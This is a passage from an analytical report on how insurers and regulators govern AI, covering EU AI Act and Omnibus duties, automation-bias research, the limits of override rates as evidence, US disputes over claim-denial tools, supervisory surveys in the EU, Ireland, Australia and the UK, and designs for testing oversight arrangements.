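| Simplified parts of the quality management system | Yes, if it has no partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes |

The concessions on quality management help insurers less than they help software firms, because insurers already meet most of that duty through Solvency II.

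The reduction in fines is larger. For breaches of most provider and deployer duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, and now for small mid-caps, the lower of the two applies. The health insurer's maximum therefore falls from €15 million to €2.7 million, which is 3% of its €90 million turnover. A large insurer with a turnover of €5 billion could face a fine of up to €150 million.

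The Act's list of duties that carry these fines includes Article 26 but not Article 27. The penalty for an insurer that skips the impact assessment will therefore depend mainly on national law and may vary considerably between countries.

The Solvency II reliefs can also indirectly affect how insurers apply the AI Act. A deployer meets its monitoring duty under the Act through its sector's governance rules, so a small and non-complex insurer with lighter governance may in practice monitor its pricing model less closely. The reliefs do not reduce its duty to assign competent people to oversee the model.

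### AI literacy

Article 4 applies to all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk class. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union explained that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of firm and was a burden, particularly for smaller ones.

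A short course on the limits of chatbots might now be enough for the health insurer's call centre staff. The change doesn't affect the underwriters who oversee the pricing model, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training. It may not help with the management body either, because Article 4 covers staff and others who deal with the operation and use of AI on the firm's behalf, and a non-executive director who only reads reports may not be among them. Insurance law still determines what she has to know.

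### Models already in use

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Omnibus delays the high-risk duties because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their authorities in time.

For some models, the duties will begin after December 2027 or not at all. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already in lawful use before 2 December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. If the health insurer launches its model in October 2027 and makes no significant design changes from 2 December onwards, it will not have to comply with Articles 14, 26 and 27. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter to public health insurers.

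The Omnibus does not define what counts as a significant change in design. Adding data from fitness trackers to the health insurer's model would probably count. Most insurers regularly re-estimate their pricing models on new claims, and it is unclear whether this counts if the model's structure and variables stay the same. If it does not, an insurer could keep updating the same model's weights for years without coming under the Act's oversight duties.

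EIOPA's Opinion would not cover such a model either, because the model would still be high-risk. So for a time, a motor insurer's pricing model could be subject to more specific expectations on human oversight than an older model that prices health cover.

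## Whether human reviewers correct AI decisions

Insurers, actuaries and supervisors disagree about who should oversee AI, but they all assume that people inside the firm can notice a system's errors and correct them. The AI Act rests on the same assumption, since it requires that people be able to override a high-risk system. That power helps a customer only if someone recognises that the decision is wrong.

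### Watching the system or reading each file

Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to accept a human on the loop because insurers could no longer automate a process if a person had to take part every time it ran. Under this approach, people would step in for "material decisions or anomalies".

The time needed to review every claim supports Insurance Europe's argument. If an insurer receives 500,000 claims a year and a handler needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them all takes more than 83,000 hours, or about a year's work for fifty people. The insurer might do more for its customers by paying five people to study samples and error rates. Insurance Europe also pointed out that bias in training data may become apparent only after a model has processed the data, so firms should check for it frequently once the system is in use. Handlers cannot do this by reviewing claims one at a time.

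Monitoring detects an error after it has harmed customers. It is also best at detecting changes. A system that has wrongly refused 3% of valid claims since launch produces no anomaly, because its figures have always included those refusals.

EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics chose between the two methods according to the use. For claims above a certain amount and for suspected fraud, it suggested that the system's output should have no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. Prior review also suits suspected fraud because insurers may have to withhold details of how they detect it, as both the group and Insurance Europe accept. A customer who cannot learn why she is under suspicion will struggle to point out a mistake, so the handler is the person most likely to find it.

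For pricing, the group accepted that a tested system's output may take effect immediately. Similar risks should have similar prices, so an underwriter who lowers one applicant's premium on a hunch is unfair to similar applicants. People should oversee the system before launch, for example by capping what it may charge vulnerable customers, and afterwards by checking the results for discrimination.

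Both recommendations are based on the idea that people help most when they have information the system lacks. A claims handler, for example, can get such information by phoning the garage. An underwriter who sees only the twelve answers used by the pricing model has little to add, and her own prejudices may influence her decision.

The two positions are therefore more similar than they appear. The federation did not define "material decisions", but the term could cover the expert group's large claims and fraud cases. Refusing a €400 claim may be material to the customer even if the amount is trivial to the insurer, and the expert group wanted firms to consider non-financial effects when deciding how much human oversight a claim needs.

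### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a claims handler pays a forged invoice that had a low fraud score. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a handler refuses a claim with a high fraud score although the photographs in the file support the customer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 study that used a simulated flying task.

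*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the recent experiment closest to insurance. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination.

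Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications, so no single choice was plainly wrong and the bias showed only across many choices. Insurers face the same difficulty when a fraud system flags one district more than another.

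Reviewers can also miss errors that are visible in a single case. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received correct advice in all six cases, and the other half received wrong advice in three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The experiment was small, but it suggests that training alone may not solve the problem.

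Task design also affects how often reviewers correct AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, with sceptics finding errors more reliably than people who liked AI. More refusals are likely to stand if an insurer's software lets a handler confirm a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to reverse it.

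Some evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made a risk tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, which fits the expert group's view of where people are useful. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Consistent with the hotline study, combining them tended to help where people were better than the system at the task, and to hurt where the system was better.

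None of these studies involved claims handlers. A handler who uses the same software for years may learn where it fails, or may stop checking its decisions. Errors are also much rarer in a working system than in an experiment that plants them in half of the cases, and research on visual search suggests that this makes them harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of target objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for claims, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as the system becomes more accurate.

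### What 10,000 claims can show

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's system recommends paying or refusing each of 10,000 claims, and 5% of its recommendations are wrong. Handlers review every recommendation and catch 40% of the errors, but they also wrongly change 1% of the correct recommendations.

The handlers correct 200 of the system's 500 errors and miss the other 300. They also wrongly change 95 of its 9,500 correct recommendations. The insurer therefore ends up with 395 wrong decisions instead of 500, a reduction of only 21%, even though the handlers catch 40% of the system's errors.

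If the supplier improves the system so that only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, and the handlers perform exactly as before, they correct 40 of the 100 errors and spoil 99 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. The insurer then has 159 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without any review. Once a system is good enough, reviewing every file can therefore add more errors than it removes. The insurer can avoid this by limiting review to cases in which handlers have relevant knowledge the system lacks.

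An insurer cannot observe most of these numbers. What it can easily count is overrides, the cases in which a handler changed the recommendation:

override rate = (system's error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct recommendations × share of those wrongly changed)

A low override rate is weak reassurance, because two very different firms can have the same one. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that handlers never change a correct recommendation.

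| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share that handlers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that reach customers | 50 | 800 |

Insurer A has a good system and attentive handlers, while Insurer B's system is wrong four times as often and its handlers barely check its decisions. A board that saw only the number of overturned decisions in its quarterly report could not tell the two firms apart.

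A second measurement can separate them. Each insurer could take 100 old claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and slip them into the handlers' queue, making sure no letter goes out. If A's handlers catch 80 and B's catch 20, dividing the override rate by the share caught gives an error rate of 2.5% for A and 10% for B. With only 100 test claims, B's true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%, still clearly higher than A's.

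The planted errors must resemble the ones the system really makes, because handlers will easily catch absurd ones and the test will overstate how well they catch real errors. Alternatively, a second handler can decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation. Unlike planted errors, this also shows whether the first handler's overrides were right.

### PxDx and nH Predict

Two disputes in American health insurance show how far a human signature can be from a human judgement, if the allegations are true.

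The insurer Cigna uses a tool called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two do not match Cigna's list, a company doctor can refuse payment. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Because the doctors signed refusals in batches, this average does not measure how long anyone read a file.

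Cigna disputed this account. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for routine tests, and stressed that the review comes after treatment and so denies nobody care. It also said the tool was not AI, which seems correct. The definition in US federal law, which KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reproduces, refers to systems that form models through automated analysis, whereas a tool that uses a list of approved pairs only applies rules that somebody wrote.

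Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. One issue was the customers' claim that PxDx in effect made decisions on medical necessity, when their plans gave those decisions to a medical director.

nH Predict is closer to AI. It comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, and it compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two dead patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to end payment for nursing care against the advice of the patients' own doctors. The news site STAT reported in the same month that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth answers that the tool is a guide for planning care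 and that its medical staff decide on coverage under Medicare's rules.

The plaintiffs also allege an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten, but the results of appeals don't establish the error rate for all refusals. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%, though it could still be unacceptably high.

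In February 2025 the Minnesota judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law displaces them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of good faith to continue, since UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so neither his ruling nor the one in California establishes how the companies used their tools.

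A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The figures are consistent with the families' account but do not show whether nH Predict caused the increase or how many refusals were wrong.

Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in one dispute, and UnitedHealth maintains that its staff made the refusals in the other. An insurer could therefore comply with a rule that only required a human decision and still have the problem the plaintiffs describe.

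### When European law looks past the signature

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an insurer cannot avoid the article merely by having an employee carry out the final step. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

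In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

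The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The same reasoning applies to an insurer that buys fraud scores. If the insurer refuses nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier may be taking automated decisions under Article 22, even though a handler at the insurer signs each letter. If the insurer calculates the score itself, it would struggle to argue that the handler's signature means Article 22 doesn't apply. It would then need to rely on one of the article's exceptions. The exceptions for contract and consent allow customers to ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the outcome. Using health data is subject to stricter conditions, usually explicit consent.

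The Court did not specify how much reliance is "strong". A handler who follows 99 scores out of 100 may be deferring to the software, or she may be reading each file and agreeing with accurate scores. The override rate cannot distinguish between the two, so the insurer needs evidence of what she does with the files.

Human intervention after the event is also weak because it helps only the people who ask for it. Colorado's general rules on automated decisions provide a similar remedy. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), consumers may request "meaningful human review" of an adverse outcome, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable, and a company that declines must support its reasons with specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its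 enforcement. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say that very few people appeal against the company's refusals. If equally few consumers request review, almost all errors will go uncorrected.

### How American examiners would test a reviewer

State insurance regulators in the United States have drafted questions relevant to this problem. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* is a set of optional questionnaires for examiners that cover an insurer's AI systems, governance, high-risk models and their data. A twelve-state trial began in March 2026, and Mondaq expects the questionnaires to become the standard framework for regulators' questions about AI, including in states outside the trial.

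Version 7.0 contains new guidance on humans in the loop. As Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains, examiners should consider three things:

1. Authority: whether the reviewer can really reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and leave a record.
2. Competence: whether she has the experience and qualifications to judge how the tool performs.
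3. Design: whether the review process supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show this through measures such as override and escalation rates.

The working group that wrote the Supplement planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14 to 17 November 2026. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas, but the paper is about investment rules. Adoption is unconfirmed, so it is safer to treat version 7.0 as a late draft.

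The tests would reveal different failures in the two American disputes. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a payment and the training to judge one, so PxDx would appear to pass until an examiner asked how the review was designed and learned of the 1.2 seconds per case. With nH Predict, the alleged 1% target would raise a problem of authority, because a reviewer who misses her target whenever she departs from a prediction is not free to correct it, even if the rules allow her to.

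The evidence that the third test suggests is weak. Insurers A and B would report the same override rate, and escalation rates have the same defect. An examiner could learn much more by asking for the results of tests with planted errors or blind second decisions. The working group did pair its questions with requests for documents, so examiners need not rely on management's description of its own controls. But it declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed, so examiners must use the NAIC's existing handbooks.

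Another change in version 7.0 could let a tool like PxDx go unexamined. Examiners may now leave generalised linear models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of the Supplement, on the ground that regulators already see these models in rate filings, the documents in which insurers justify their prices. That reason holds for pricing formulas but not for rules that refuse claims, which would not normally appear in a rate filing. The exclusion is discretionary, and Legal 500 notes that the type of model is only one factor in deciding whether to look more closely. An examiner who finds doctors approving a simple tool's refusals in batches should therefore still ask about the tool, because reviewers can be just as inattentive when checking the output of simple rules as when checking that of a neural network.

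## What surveys and supervisory reviews show about oversight in firms

Surveys and supervisory reviews come closer to daily work inside insurers than experiments, which test reviewers on tasks that researchers designed. But most surveys and reviews depend on what firms report about themselves.

### EIOPA's survey of 347 insurers

In May 2025, EIOPA (2025) invited insurers to describe their use of generative AI. It chose this subject over AI in general partly to keep the survey simple, so the results contain little on pricing models and older fraud systems. National supervisors sent out the questionnaire, and any insurer could answer until 15 July. EIOPA (2026) published the results in February, with answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. These firms write an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026), a summary by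 the consultancy iason.

Some figures below come from two law firms' accounts of the full results, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) and Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026).

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Insurers already using generative AI | 65% |
| Insurers planning to use it within three years | 23% |
| Uses in the back office, such as extracting data from invoices | 64% of uses |
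| Uses that face customers, such as chatbots | 36% of uses |
| Uses that involve AI agents | 84 of 957, or about 9% |
| Insurers with a dedicated AI policy | 49%, up from a quarter in 2023 |
| Users of generative AI with such a policy | Almost 70% |

Most of these uses were still trials, including 75% of those that face customers, according to the commentator Andres Lehtmets. Insurers mainly chose systems that support a person's decision, and Mitton and Smith report that insurers still treat a human in the loop as a core principle. However, the 9% figure for agents leaves out other uses that run without human review, such as a simple chatbot that tells a customer whether her policy covers a burst pipe before any employee reads the answer.

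The figures on policies are the most direct evidence about governance. About 226 of the 347 insurers used generative AI, and roughly 70 of those had no dedicated AI policy. Insurers that had no policy but expected to write one within three years made up 16% of users, which leaves some 30 that reported neither a policy nor a plan for one. EIOPA lets insurers put their AI rules into existing frameworks, and many of these firms may only have been running trials, so the lack of a dedicated policy is less alarming than it sounds. But a policy is also only a basic step, and DLA Piper reports that far fewer insurers had gone on to adopt comprehensive AI governance.

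EIOPA's final Opinion can't have caused the increase since 2023, because insurers had finished answering the survey three weeks before the Opinion appeared. The draft Opinion, the AI Act and the spread of chatbots could all have contributed.

These figures don't support one way of dividing responsibility over another. An insurer whose board has written an AI policy would give the same answer whether the board oversees the policy directly, gives it to one executive or leaves it to a committee.

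The survey is also a poor guide to small insurers. Fewer than one in five of the more than 2,000 insurers operating under Solvency II responded, although the respondents sell most of the insurance. A small insurer with no interest in AI had little reason to fill in the questionnaire, so the true share of insurers with an AI policy could be well below 49%.

EIOPA based its conclusion that insurers were maintaining "strong human oversight" on what insurers told their supervisors, and insurers had an obvious reason to present their controls in a good light. An insurer could honestly report that an employee reads every AI-written letter without knowing how many mistakes she misses. Some insurers already log staff prompts and the software's answers. Supervisors could ask for a sample of these logs and check the answers against the policy terms, which would test oversight better than asking insurers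 again whether it exists.

### Ireland's register-keepers

The Central Bank of Ireland combined its survey with EIOPA's request for information, so the two are not independent. Its figure of 85% is higher than EIOPA's 65% at least partly because it counts any use of AI. The law firm William Fry reports in its account of the March 2026 newsletter that most of this use was not autonomous. Firms were setting up registers of their AI uses and adding AI to their policies. William Fry doesn't give the number of firms surveyed or say who was responsible for the registers.

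People can only oversee AI systems they know about, so a register helps, but it does not show that anyone acts on the information in it. For example, a register may list a claims model, its supplier and its owner, even though the owner has not checked the model's error rate since launch.

Irish supervisors seem to have been less satisfied than the survey answers suggest. The consultancy RSM Ireland reports that they observed shortcomings in accountability frameworks, explainability and data governance. It doesn't specify what was wrong with the accountability frameworks, so an insurer can't tell from this whether to appoint someone or divide the work more clearly among existing staff.

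The Central Bank of Ireland expects to publish further supervisory findings later in 2026. It has published a document on a pre-application process for the proportionality measures. Firms that use the process will have to explain how they would govern themselves with fewer people or less frequent reviews. The Central Bank could also ask them who oversees their AI systems.

### What APRA found in large Australian firms

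The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. In late 2025 it examined how some of the largest firms were using AI. APRA (2026) set out the common weaknesses in a letter to the whole industry on 30 April.

APRA's findings deserve more weight than survey answers, because a supervisor can question what a firm tells it. They are much harder to quantify, though, because APRA writes of "many" boards and "few" firms without giving numbers. The letter clearly concerns insurers, since they were in the sample and claims triage is one of the uses APRA mentions. But it reports on banks, insurers and trustees together, so it does not show whether insurers did better or worse than banks. APRA also wrote the letter to point out weaknesses, so it had little reason to describe firms that were doing well.

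Boards were keen on the benefits of AI, particularly for productivity and customer service, but many were still acquiring the technical knowledge to challenge management about the risks. They relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. If a supplier told an insurer's board that its model settles 70% of claims within an hour, a well-informed board member would ask how many valid claims the model refuses, and what happens to claims if the supplier's service fails for a week.

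This finding supports EIOPA's demand that members of the management body know how their firm uses AI. It is also a reason not to expect the board to provide most of the oversight, since a board can be responsible for every AI system and still be unable to recognise a bad one.

Many existing internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, automated decisions and AI-written code. They tested systems at fixed points and by sample, although a model's accuracy can decline between tests. Few firms monitored their models continuously. Checks on cyber security, data, privacy and suppliers were often fragmented, although a single AI system can raise problems in all of these areas.

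APRA's findings suggest that staff in existing functions have only some of the knowledge that AI oversight requires, although those who prefer to rely on these functions argue that the staff already have it. A good auditor knows how to test whether claims staff follow a procedure, but may not know how to test a language model that answers the same question differently from one day to the next. An insurer could train the auditor or hire someone to help without appointing an AI officer.

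The letter contains less about named persons. Since March 2025, Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has required insurers to register the senior people accountable for each part of the business. The insurers in APRA's sample had been under the regime for several months when APRA found these weaknesses, so naming people was evidently not enough to prevent them in that time. APRA did not compare firms that made one executive responsible for AI with firms that divided the responsibility among several, and the weaknesses might have been worse without the regime.

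APRA's expectations are consistent with dividing responsibility for AI among several executives. It addressed its detailed observations to chief risk officers, chief technology officers and chief information security officers, and did not ask for an AI officer. It does want firms to establish who owns an AI system at each stage, from design until the firm stops using it. Firms can easily forget the last stage. For example, an insurer may switch to a new claims model while one office keeps using the old one, which nobody monitors any more.

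APRA also found that AI policies can be weak controls. Some staff used AI tools outside the approved rules, and firms often relied on written instructions or on discovering misuse afterwards. A technical block would do more than a written rule to stop staff from pasting medical reports into a public chatbot, but an insurer with only the written rule would still count among the 49% in EIOPA's survey.

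The letter partly supports Insurance Europe's position, because APRA proposed no additional requirements for now and most firms recognised that existing standards applied to AI. But few had turned those standards into working governance, which is hard to reconcile with the federation's confidence that insurers' existing systems are already sufficient. In *APRA's AI letter*, the lawyers Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) write that the letter was nevertheless the first to set out APRA's expectations of boards and accountable executives specifically about AI. APRA may take enforcement action against firms that fail to control their AI risks in proportion to their size, scale and complexity.

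APRA examined only large firms, but its findings on suppliers also matter for small insurers. Some of the firms depended on one provider for several AI uses. Few had tested how they would replace a critical provider, and APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights or model updates. If some of Australia's largest financial firms lack such terms, a mutual with forty employees is unlikely to get them by negotiating alone. It might do better by negotiating jointly with other small insurers.

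### The FCA's review of cyber security

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed a much narrower subject, the use of frontier AI (the most capable models available) to find security weaknesses in firms' own software. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* dates the review to 2 September 2026, when the Bank of England published a companion article. The FCA summarised what firms had told it and introduced no new rules or expectations. It did not give the number or types of firms or mention insurers, so the review is only indirect evidence about insurers.

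The firms reported that finding weaknesses had become much faster than fixing them. For example, if an AI tool flags 1,000 possible weaknesses in an insurer's systems in a month and the firm's experts dismiss 80% of them, 200 still need repair. A technology team that can safely repair 50 a month would need four months to fix them, and the tool would produce more findings in that time.

In this example, naming someone responsible for the repairs would achieve little unless she could hire engineers or postpone other work. An AI officer who only advises would be in a weak position. A chief operations officer could move staff between projects, though the delayed project would also be hers. This modestly favours giving responsibility to an executive with a budget.

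The FCA suggests that firms ask who owns decisions about using frontier AI in cyber security, whether people with cyber, technology and business experience assess the results, and how staff can escalate important findings. It does not recommend a particular post. Going by the first two questions, a firm probably needs both a responsible person and several kinds of expertise. The FCA also thinks risk committees and senior leaders may need a clearer view of how AI affects the repair of weaknesses and the firm's dependence on suppliers.

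Firms said they still relied on specialists to decide which security findings were genuine and which to deal with first. An insurer could have the same problem if its fraud model flags 900 claims a month and investigators can examine only 300. Either the rest will wait or the investigators will hurry. Security specialists can often test whether a weakness is real by trying to exploit it, but claims handlers rarely have such a quick way to find out whether a customer is lying.

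### Whether naming a person changes conduct

In December 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the finances of UK banks and insurers, published the best-known evaluation of named accountability, under the UK's Senior Managers regime. A large majority of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour.

This is encouraging, but firms were again giving their opinion to their own supervisor. The PRA also had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime, and banks were changing for other reasons in the same years, including heavy fines and new pay rules after the financial crisis. The evaluation predates the general use of language models, so it cannot show whether formally naming a senior manager as responsible improves her oversight of AI.

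In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main technology supplier adequately. TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. The case is relevant to insurance executives who buy claims models because the central question was how far a manager could rely on a supplier's assurances.

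The TSB case shows that a regulator can hold one person responsible for a technology failure, but it is not evidence that the threat of a personal fine prevents such failures. TSB had a named senior manager in charge of its technology, and the migration still went wrong. The regulator also took five years to reach a decision, and a typical AI system would have had several new versions in that time. The fine may have made other managers more careful, but the case does not show whether it did.

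Comparing firms that have an AI officer with firms that do not could easily mislead. In this invented example, 100 insurers report the share of valid claims that they wrongly refuse:

| Insurers | With an AI officer | Without an AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 firms, 2% | 10 firms, 2% |
| Small | 10 firms, 5% | 40 firms, 5% |
| Average across firms | 2.6% | 4.4% |

In this example, insurers with an AI officer have a lower average error rate (2.6%) than those without one (4.4%) because large insurers make fewer mistakes and are also more likely to appoint an officer. Among large insurers, and among small ones, having an officer makes no difference, so appointing one would not reduce an insurer's mistakes.

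The bias can also make AI officers look less effective than they are. An insurer may appoint an officer because its claims system has just failed badly. For a year or two, firms with officers would then have worse records than firms without them, even if every officer did excellent work. Reported incidents would be particularly misleading, because an officer who tests systems properly will find errors that nobody used to count.

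### What governance costs firms of different sizes

Insurers complain about cost, as they did in the Irish survey, more often than they measure it. In EIOPA's survey, the leading obstacles were data privacy and security, regulatory compliance, and a shortage of skilled staff. DLA Piper adds that insurers had trouble recruiting suitable people and training existing staff. None of these sources gives a cost per claim or shows how the cost differs between a mutual and a multinational.

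A frequently quoted 2021 study for the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none, and that maintaining it would cost about €71,400 a year. For the earlier health insurer with €90 million in premiums, setup would cost about 0.2% to 0.4% of one year's premiums, and annual maintenance about 0.08%. For an insurer with €5 billion in premiums, the same maintenance would cost little more than 0.001%.

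These percentages are estimates of what a proposed law would cost, not what firms had spent. They exaggerate what an insurer would pay, because the final AI Act treats insurers that comply with their existing governance rules as meeting most of the quality management duty. A large insurer would pay more than a small one because it has more systems to cover.

In a useful cost survey, supervisors could ask insurers how many hours staff spent on testing, documents, meetings and reviewing decisions for each AI system, and how much they paid outside auditors, rather than asking for opinions. They would also need to ask which of these tasks the firm would have done anyway. A small insurer that would have tested its claims model without the rules should count only the extra work as a cost of the rules.

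### Comparisons that would tell the arrangements apart

Supervisors could learn more by following the same insurers before and after a change in who is responsible. Suppose thirty insurers give one senior manager responsibility for all their AI, and the share of valid claims they wrongly refuse falls from 4% to 2.5%. In thirty similar insurers that change nothing, the share falls from 4% to 3.2% because the software has improved. The senior manager's apparent effect is then the difference between the two falls:

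(4% − 2.5%) − (4% − 3.2%) = 0.7 percentage points

Anyone who looked only at the first group would credit the senior managers with the full 1.5 points. The calculation is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which is more plausible when the insurers are similar in size and use similar systems.

From May 2027, Québec's regulator will expect each insurer to have one senior manager accountable for all AI. Researchers could then study the effect of naming such a manager by comparing insurers in Québec with insurers elsewhere in Canada. But many large insurers operate in both places. Canada's federal regulator will also apply a new guideline on model risk from the same date, which may improve the control of AI in both groups and make any separate effect of the named manager harder to detect.

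An experiment would be more reliable than surveys and supervisory reviews. A supervisor could recruit volunteers among insurers with similar claims systems and randomly assign each to one of three arrangements. In the first, department heads would report directly to the board. In the second, a named senior manager would oversee all the systems and have the power to suspend them. In the third, a committee drawn from existing functions would have that role and power. If enough firms took part, random assignment would largely remove the bias that arises because better-run firms choose different arrangements from other firms. Each firm's board would keep ultimate responsibility, as the law requires.

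The supervisor would then need measurements that do not depend on what firms choose to report. For example, a second person could decide a sample of closed claims again without seeing the first decision. The supervisor could also arrange a harmless fault, such as by submitting test claims with a changed invoice layout that the system misreads, and record how many days pass before someone stops the system. If the committee took nine days and the senior manager took two, insurers would have a good reason to prefer the senior manager, at least for faults of that kind.

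The trial should include enough small insurers to give a separate result for them, and it should record the hours each arrangement takes. A named manager might save a large insurer several days but make no difference in a firm where the head of claims already works near the actuary.
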